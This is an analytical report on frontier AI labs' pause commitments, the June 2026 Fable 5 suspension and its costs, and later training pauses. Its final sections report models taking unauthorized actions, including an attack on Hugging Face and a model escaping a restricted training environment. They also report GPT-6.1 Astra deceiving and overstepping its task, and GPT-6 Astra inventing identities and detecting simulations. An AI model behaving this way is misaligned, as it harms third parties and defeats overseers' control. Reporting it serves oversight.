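The idea of an exception for competition is as old as the policies. Karnofsky had worked on the original concept in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR suggested that a developer might continue if its rivals' progress was unacceptably risky and it had tried everything else to prevent that risk. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

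Anthropic's version of the exception was narrow at first and later widened, as Williams and Freund (2026) describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The first policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the existing risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

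OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework v2* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability, meaning one that significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. But OpenAI may lower that requirement if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released such a system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

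The clause concerns safeguards, but it also makes a pause less likely, because OpenAI could release a model under the lower requirement instead of waiting to meet the original one. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at the time. The condition about staying more protective would stop two companies that both followed it from undercutting each other. But if a third company had no such rule, both could lower their safeguards to just above that company's level. The clause may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

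In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would do much less good if only one developer adopted them, and warned that the company's own adoption might depend on what others did. This wording leaves room for Google DeepMind to do less simply because others have not acted, whereas OpenAI needs a confirmed case of a careless rival before it can lower its safeguards.

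### What Anthropic removed and added in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It removed its pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead, and turned its planned protection against theft by states into a recommendation for the industry. The ASL-3 safeguards stayed in force.

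Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also reversed its starting position. Previously it began with strict requirements for future models and could relax them if rivals did less. Now it begins with looser requirements and tightens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals that the company grades itself on but does not have to meet. One goal was to build an internal method that gets past its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early.

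The other new document is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If Anthropic justifies continuing largely by arguing that rivals already pose similar risks, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report.

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains what remains of the promise to delay. It covers three situations.

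- Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument about its own. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it matches them.
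- A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, which is a very high bar. The appendix also leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and only some of them are careful. Anthropic made no commitment to delay in that case. Karnofsky expected the appendix to do little good or harm, and saw it mainly as a signal of intent.

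Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. An April revision, which Anthropic described as a clarification, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Later that month it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The May version narrowed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to models that could replace scarce world-class experts.

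Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. The threshold does not apply if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. The July version also requires that at least 200 staff see the complete Risk Reports, instead of everyone with regular clearance. None of these revisions restored the promise to pause.

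### Whether the least careful would set the pace

Anthropic defended the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

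Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (also reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). He said stopping would not help anyone and Anthropic would probably lose its relevance, and he denied that the company was making a U-turn. But Kaplan was describing a case in which others went ahead and Anthropic added no risk of its own. Mowshowitz objected that the new policy also lets Anthropic reach a dangerous threshold first, when no careless rival is ahead of it and the risk it adds may not be small.

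The argument also depends on how much influence a company loses when it pauses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two careless developers would create 10 units of risk by themselves, but create only 8 when they copy a careful company's safety work. The careful company adds 1 unit, so the total is 9 if it carries on. If it pauses and loses all its influence, the total rises to 10, and Anthropic's argument holds. If it pauses but keeps half its influence, the total stays at 9, and if it keeps more than half, pausing is safer.

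Nobody has measured that share, but Anthropic's chief executive does not think it would fall to zero. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that a company that is not the leader can still pull others towards better practices, but less strongly. He also acknowledges that staying ahead speeds up the whole field, which is a further drawback of carrying on that the invented numbers do not include.

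Karnofsky gives a different reason for staying in front. He compares the situation to a race in which the leader can most credibly propose a draw. A company that has stopped, he argues, will seem to want others to stop because it is losing. He accepts that a lone pause could alarm governments into acting and might one day be justified. In early 2026, though, he thought one would look like a false alarm, because the evidence was too weak either to show that the risk was low or to convince others that it was high.

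### What a broken promise costs

Many of Anthropic's critics did not think its earlier promise was reason enough to pause. Oliver Habryka, one of the most persistent, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed with abandoning it, but wanted the company held to account for breaking its word. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. One employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that he and his colleagues had made the commitments sound firmer than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgement.

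Mowshowitz argues that the damage extends well beyond Anthropic. If the lab best known for caution drops a promise before giving up much to keep it, other labs have less reason to make sacrifices, and governments have less reason to believe any of them. An agreement to slow down together works only if each company trusts the others to stick to it when that becomes difficult. Dropping the promise because coordination had failed could therefore make later coordination harder.

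Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, and that changing it at the last moment, with a dangerous model ready for release, would have sent a worse signal. He also thinks governments should learn that companies can't keep the risks low by themselves. Both replies are reasonable, but they do more to justify announcing the change early than to address the loss of trust. Karnofsky admits that governments may also conclude, less helpfully, that the companies' safety recommendations are empty talk.

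Williams and Freund reached a more favourable view in their assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, though the opinions are their own. They first reacted negatively, because they thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought that an actual pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report admitting to high risk would get far less attention. On reflection, they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They also valued the new reports, particularly for covering models that the company uses only internally.

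But Williams and Freund also thought that Anthropic could have made less burdensome binding commitments, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of safety staff. They wrote that it should campaign harder for regulation if it believes that no company can solve the problem alone. They warned that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks might copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

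### How much evidence the labs had

Anthropic based its argument on a situation it feared, which it wrote "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, rather than on a company that had paused and suffered for it. Karnofsky expected that a company that paused alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals recruit and raise money. He was well placed to judge, but this was a forecast, and he chose not to name the rivals he had in mind.

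The best evidence for a large penalty for pausing is Google's long wait to release a chatbot, since the company still trailed OpenAI in users after its models had caught up. But Google continued its research while it waited. A lab that stopped training would fall behind in technology as well, so Google's losses may understate the losses Anthropic feared. And few labs have Google's money to spend on catching up.

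Anthropic's own history suggests a smaller penalty. It held back the first Claude for about six months in 2022, and in April 2026 Mowshowitz, while criticizing the company, placed its models "very clearly" at the frontier. But that was one delay in a young market, and it doesn't show what a halt of several years would do in a crowded one. The brief product removals of 2025 are even less informative because they didn't affect the companies' research.

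The labs also have a financial interest in believing that a pause would be ruinous, because that belief justifies carrying on. The belief may still be correct, and Williams and Freund, who have no such interest, also consider the collective action problem real. But a lab that expects a large penalty for pausing won't pause for long enough to find out whether it is right.

Later in 2026 both companies stopped some work, although neither had made a simple promise to do so. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose in November on news of a delay. Mowshowitz had expected Anthropic to keep going almost regardless of risk, and promised to admit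 publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for a long time at real cost.

That November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he argued that the industry should slow down. In the same essay he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If that is true, the company has done so several times and remained among the leaders, which is some evidence that such losses are not always permanent.

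## Anthropic's worldwide suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it had little experience of what it would lose by pausing. On 12 June, action by the US government led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, its best publicly available model, for every customer in the world, three days after launching it. Customers got it back on 1 July. This is the longest known withdrawal of a flagship model that a company was still trying to sell. The 19-day suspension probably cost Anthropic a small part of its June sales. Its revenue growth didn't slow sharply until the following quarter, when Fable was back on sale, and other causes explain that slowdown better.

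### From launch to return

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. It sold Fable, which had strong safeguards against misuse, to everyone, and Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

The US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an export control, a rule that restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and it barred all foreign nationals from both models, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The government acted on a report that users could bypass some of Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic considered the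 flaw minor and no more dangerous than what rival models already allowed.

The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot, so it disabled the models for everybody. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that same night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A company that already had such controls might have been able to keep serving its home market.

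On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, first on Anthropic's own services and then on the cloud platforms that resell it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so Fable 5 is slightly more restrictive than it was before the suspension.

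### What customers lost and kept

All other Claude models stayed online. The strongest, Opus 4.8, had been handling requests that Fable's filters flagged as sensitive, such as those about hacking or biology, since the launch. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. During the suspension, customers had to use Opus or another model for everything. Anthropic's announcement did not mention an automatic transfer, so developers whose software called Fable by name probably had to change the model name themselves.

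How much customers lost depended on their work. Anthropic said Fable's advantage over its older models grew with the length and complexity of the task. The payments company Stripe, which had tried the model before launch, reported that in one day Fable finished a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months. Someone drafting emails would hardly have noticed the switch to an older Claude model, but a customer with a job like Stripe's had no good substitute among them.

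Few customers are likely to have become dependent on Fable in three days, and the software they had already built ran on older models, which still worked. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note written before the suspension, argued that customers had built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that they would not replace it even if a rival had a better model. The order did not affect the models Claude Code used, so the difficulty of switching helped Anthropic, though it might not have if the government had barred Opus.

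Anthropic suspended its new models but kept the old ones available, so its customers went back to what they had been using the week before. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, by contrast, users lost an old model they had grown attached to and were left with a new one.

Anthropic had included Fable in its paid plans at no extra charge for 14 days, until 22 June, and subscribers lost ten of those days to the suspension. Anthropic made up for this in July by letting them use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable, at first until 7 July. By the time Willison (2026) wrote about the offer, Anthropic had extended it to 19 July, partly, he thought, because of competition from OpenAI.

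Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, said the suspension hurt defenders as well as attackers, because companies used the same models to find flaws in their own code (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

### Where businesses spent their money

The best data on customers come from Ramp, which manages business expenses and can see which AI suppliers its clients pay. In April, before the suspension, 34.4% of those clients paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put Anthropic at 43.5% in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June, which implies about 42.4% in June, eight points higher than in April. Unless nearly all of that rise came in May, Anthropic was still gaining customers in June, when its best model was mostly unavailable.

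Ramp's measure would miss businesses that spent less on Anthropic without leaving it. It counts any business that pays Anthropic for anything, so one that moved half its work to OpenAI in June would still appear in the total. Spending data point to a temporary loss. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, based on payments made with Slash's cards, found that Anthropic "retook the lead from OpenAI" in July, which implies that OpenAI was ahead in June. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a press article reposted on the Link mailing list, reported that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the order, and had since rebounded.

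Developers who could switch easily seem to have used more of other companies' models. OpenRouter offers hundreds of models through a single connection, and its weekly traffic grew from about 24 trillion tokens in the first full week of June to 32 trillion in the third. Anthropic's share shrank, and the main gains went to GLM, a Chinese family of open-weight models. But the latest version, GLM-5.2, came out as an open-weight model in that third week, while Fable was offline. A cheap and capable new model would have taken some of Anthropic's share anyway, and the traffic figures don't show how much of the loss was due to the suspension. Anthropic's total traffic may not have fallen, because its smaller share was of a larger total.

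Foreign customers had the most reason to leave, because the order was aimed at them. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that they might gradually move to domestic suppliers, though he thought Europe had no real alternative to the American models. Ramp's figures cover only US businesses, so they exclude these customers. If a German bank decided in June never to rely on a model that the US government could switch off, Anthropic would lose future contracts with that bank, and the loss would take time to show.

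### How much Anthropic lost in sales

There is no public figure for the sales Anthropic lost during the suspension, but its later sales allow a rough estimate. Willison reproduced Ramp's breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models for July, when Fable was available all month. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of the spending and Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, for 8.3%. Fable came third, so its share was no higher than 8.3%.

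In May, Anthropic's run rate, meaning its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, passed $47 billion, Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, reported. By July it was above $65 billion, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. If Fable would have earned 8.3% of revenue while it was offline, the calculation is:

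at the May rate: $47 billion ÷ 365 × 19 days × 8.3% = about $200 million

at the July rate: $65 billion ÷ 365 × 19 days × 8.3% = about $280 million

Either amount is around 2% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter. The true loss could be smaller, because customers who switched to Opus 4.8 kept paying Anthropic, at half of Fable's price for output, and subscribers weren't paying extra for Fable until 23 June. It could also be larger, because Fable had no equal in June, whereas in July it competed with new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and some potential customers may already have gone elsewhere. But even with twice the share, the lost sales would be less than 5% of the quarter's revenue.

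### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. It told investors on 14 October that it had taken $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, as Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, noted. The company's amended prospectus of 2 November raised this slightly, to $16,956 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The quarterly figures look like this:

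| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on the previous quarter | Fable 5 on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | n/a | No |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion, or 144% | 9 to 12 June |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion, or 47% | From 1 July |

Quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% straight after the suspension, which suggests that the suspension did damage. Some slowdown was inevitable, since growing by 144% again would have required $28 billion in revenue in the third quarter. But the increase in dollars was also about $1.4 billion smaller than the second quarter's, and that needs an explanation.

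Lost sales can't explain the slowdown in the third quarter, because nearly all of them fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. By reducing second-quarter revenue, they would have raised the third quarter's growth rate. If Anthropic had earned another $280 million in June, its third-quarter growth would have been about 43% instead of 47%. The suspension could have caused the slowdown only if it did lasting harm, by driving customers away or discouraging them from adopting Fable once it returned.

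The timing is also evidence against a large lasting effect. Anthropic's run rate rose by more than a third between May and July, a period that includes the whole suspension. Third-quarter revenue works out at $68 billion a year, barely above the July figure. If the two figures are comparable, growth slowed only in August and September, when Fable had been back for a month or more. But investors' newsletters and company accounts don't always count revenue the same way, and some customers may have begun testing rivals in June and moved their work only later.

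Mowshowitz offered four other explanations in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026): Fable's rules on keeping customers' data, dislike of Anthropic's recent models, a strong new model from OpenAI, and the time of year. The prospectus gives another explanation, lower prices.

The data rules probably did hurt Fable. From the model's launch, Anthropic kept all traffic on Fable for 30 days to detect misuse, which is hard to accept for a business that has promised its clients confidentiality. Anthropic admitted on 12 June that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". It had announced the rules as its own policy three days before the order, although the article on the Link mailing list blamed the Trump administration for them. The rules would have deterred the same customers even if Fable had never gone offline. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)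 reported that Anthropic added privacy safeguards for businesses and cut costs for some users when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, which suggests that the company had heard complaints about both.

Disappointment with the models is harder to confirm. Mowshowitz wrote that people disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Yet Opus 4.8 took the largest share of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic in July, and Opus 5, which came out on 24 July at a lower price than Fable, soon overtook Fable in business spending. Customers can dislike a model and still buy it, and the spending breakdown leaves out anyone who had stopped paying Anthropic. But it does suggest that Anthropic's own cheaper models took much of Fable's business, which would reduce revenue per customer even if no customers left.

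OpenAI's recovery is a stronger explanation. It launched GPT-5.6 in July at a much lower price than Fable, and Willison judged one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to be clearly in Fable's class. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by 35% in the first part of the quarter, to more than $40 billion. That growth also weakens the case for a seasonal slump, which should have hurt OpenAI too. But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that business adoption of AI slowed overall in August, when Anthropic's share rose by only 0.34 points to 43.8%, so the season may have played some part.

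Price is the only cause of the slowdown for which Anthropic has given a figure. Lower prices on new versions and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is more than twice the estimate of sales lost during the suspension. It would also account for a good part of the $1.4 billion difference between the second quarter's revenue increase and the third's, though earlier price cuts may have reduced the second quarter's increase too.

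Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The suspension had little to do with the loss, which the company attributed mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching donations.

Stronger competition and lower prices are therefore the most likely main causes of the slowdown. The suspension may still have made it harder for Anthropic to compete. Fable launched on 9 June, and by 12 July at the latest OpenAI had a model of the same class. Anthropic had the best generally available model for at most 33 days, and Fable was offline for 19 of them. Businesses that would have tried it in June could wait and buy something cheaper in July. Ramp described Fable's adoption as "mediocre", perhaps partly because Anthropic lost more than half of its best selling period. Nobody has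 measured this effect, but if rivals catch up within weeks, a pause of a few weeks can use up most of a company's lead even when its customers stay.

### Valuation and the plan to go public

The suspension came at an awkward time for Anthropic's owners. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in late May, and it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported. Its shares were not listed in June, so an event study of how the suspension affected their price is impossible.

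The nearest thing to a share price was a contract on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where traders can bet on the value of private companies. The contract fell by 3.7% after the order, to about $1,627, according to *Anthropic Pre-IPO Bets Slide After US Ban Hits Claude Fable 5*. A fall of that size in a valuation of $965 billion would be a loss of about $36 billion. But outstanding bets on Anthropic totaled only about $8.6 million, so a few traders could have moved the price, which had earlier peaked above $1,800. The fall is reasonable evidence that investors thought the news was bad, but it is a very poor measure of how bad.

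Official valuations were updated too slowly to show how the suspension affected Anthropic's value. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, raised the value of part of its stake by about $50.5 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 June, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The increase reflected the price that investors had paid in recent funding rounds, the last of which took place before the order.

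The forecasting company FutureSearch made comparable estimates before the order, during the suspension and after it ended, and published them in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Its central forecasts hardly changed. It expected Anthropic to list in December 2026 and to be worth about $1.05 trillion 90 days after listing. On 18 June, with Fable offline, it put the value at $1.09 trillion and attributed the rise to SpaceX's successful listing.

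FutureSearch's worst-case forecasts for Anthropic became much worse during the suspension. Before it, FutureSearch gave Anthropic a one-in-ten chance of being worth less than $750 billion. It lowered that threshold to $627 billion during the suspension, then raised it to about $720 billion after Fable returned, reversing roughly three-quarters of the drop. It also cut its estimate of the chance of a listing before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78% during the suspension. These are one forecaster's judgements, and no investor had to stake money on them. They fit the plausible view that a short suspension costs little but makes investors worry about a long one.

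By the autumn, commentators were discussing a listing at $2 trillion, twice the May valuation. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the central date in FutureSearch's forecast. The order may have raised doubts, but it did not delay the sale past the date forecasters had expected before the order was issued.

### A stop that Anthropic opposed

Anthropic suspended the models under a government order that it opposed from the first evening. It called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new model launches. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the disputed ability as normal in any model that writes secure code. Customers who believed them had little reason to think worse of Fable and could blame the government for the inconvenience. Customers might react quite differently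 if a company withdrew its flagship over a danger it had found itself, because the company would be telling them that the product was unsafe.

The case also does not test Karnofsky's prediction about how a lone pause would look, because Anthropic spent those weeks insisting that its model was safe. Anthropic did not have to stop its research, though the order may have slowed it by cutting off foreign employees. Any delay was probably short, since Anthropic released Opus 5 less than four weeks after Fable returned.

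Everyone involved also expected the suspension to end. Linthicum expected it to last 48 hours, but it lasted far longer. FutureSearch's central estimate on 18 June was a return on 22 July, though it allowed for a delay into January 2027. A customer who expects a model back in a few weeks has little reason to pay for a move to another supplier, especially with Opus 4.8 still available. If the government had announced a two-year ban, the same customers might have started leaving at once. Their patience in June is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to an indefinite suspension.

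The order added a political risk that a voluntary pause would not carry. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists the June restrictions among the government actions that could hurt its business, and warns that similar ones could follow and cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A prospectus has to list what might go wrong, so the warning is not evidence that customers had left. Investors who marked Anthropic down in June may have worried more about the government's power to impose restrictions again than about 19 days without Fable.

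That risk is also hard to separate from Anthropic's older dispute with the Pentagon. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off them, Roytburg reported. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the prospectus warns that this dispute could also lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. A business that hesitated to sign with Anthropic that summer could have been worried about either conflict, and might not have distinguished between them.

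## Training pauses and OpenAI's withheld model, July to November 2026

In the weeks after Fable 5 returned, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training, this time by choice. Models they were testing had taken unauthorized actions on real computer systems, including an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face in July. Existing products stayed on sale. In September OpenAI also cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but customers kept its predecessor and got a successor about seven weeks later. The few costs that have been quantified are small. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell steeply in September, but the fall followed a call for the whole industry to slow down, not a pause.

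### What the two companies stopped

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each job before letting it resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage, which follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that did not yet meet its new security rules.

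OpenAI had another reason to stop, having determined on 7 August that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the framework committed the company to pause development at that level while it worked out more safeguards. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies".

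Anthropic disclosed its own pause about two weeks after OpenAI. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a more limited pause, in which Anthropic stopped only the higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises) and had already resumed most of the work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company paused outsiders' hacking tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests.

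OpenAI paused again on 25 September, five days after an internal research model found a gap in the filters around a restricted training environment and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The pause covered training, evaluations and any use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI gave no date for resuming. It said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again as AI developed, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). It also abandoned the run in which the model had escaped and planned to start a new one, so some of the computing power it had already used was probably wasted.

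### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

On 28 July, between the attack and OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint letter about slowing down. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later 1,171. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

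The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would make it possible to control the speed of automated AI research across all the leading companies. It does not ask anyone to pause. The signatories thought that AI might soon do most of the work of improving AI, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They wanted the world to be able to slow down if that happened.

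They wrote that they wanted a common mechanism because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented in a personal capacity that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Anthropic had argued much the same in February when it dropped its promise to pause. A joint slowdown would avoid that problem, but each company would need some way to check that the others had slowed, and a company's announcement that it has paused some of its training doesn't provide that.

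Another reason to involve a government is that competitors who agree among themselves to hold back their products risk breaking competition law. TechSpot reported that Sam Altman helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit when he backed a call by Amodei in September for the industry to slow down. In its post, Anthropic asked for a mechanism that was "lawful, verifiable, effective", and a private agreement might not be lawful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, still wanted the labs to start designing mechanisms before the government got involved.

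OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published his opposition the same day, arguing that predictions of AI doom and centralized control were the greater danger, according to 虎嗅网's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). Other critics suspected that companies losing their lead wanted regulators to change the rules. By late September, the US government had not taken up the idea of slowing down. President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

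Some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer pauses. The commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the letter. The letter can't have caused OpenAI's first restrictions, which came about a week earlier, but it may have made the later announcements easier, since the companies' leaders had just said publicly that slowing down might become necessary.

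### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. These faults are worse together, because a user who can't trust the model's account of its work may not find out that it has overstepped.

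The faults also mattered most in the work OpenAI had built the model to do. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched only that month, stayed on sale, so customers lost an upgrade they had never used. OpenAI had also added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before the cancellation.

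But GPT-6 Astra had related problems. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These included inventing identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but the institute still found the behaviour concerning. OpenAI had judged GPT-6.1 Astra to be worse than its predecessors on deception, so treating the two models differently may have been justified on safety grounds. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was also much cheaper than withdrawing GPT-6 Astra, which would have cut OpenAI's existing revenue at once.

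Most of the British academics quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less enthusiastic, saying that slowing down was not the point and that the more AI companies talked about it, the less change he saw.

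In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit for the decision but thought it negligent to leave such decisions to a private company. He expected the cancellation to hurt OpenAI, because it came the day before the company's developer conference and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. He also thought Anthropic might take advantage, and that Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had huge incentives to release their own models despite safety concerns. These were forecasts, and users who promise to switch may not do so. OpenAI had faced a much louder protest after removing GPT-4o in 2025, without any clear loss of users.

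### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

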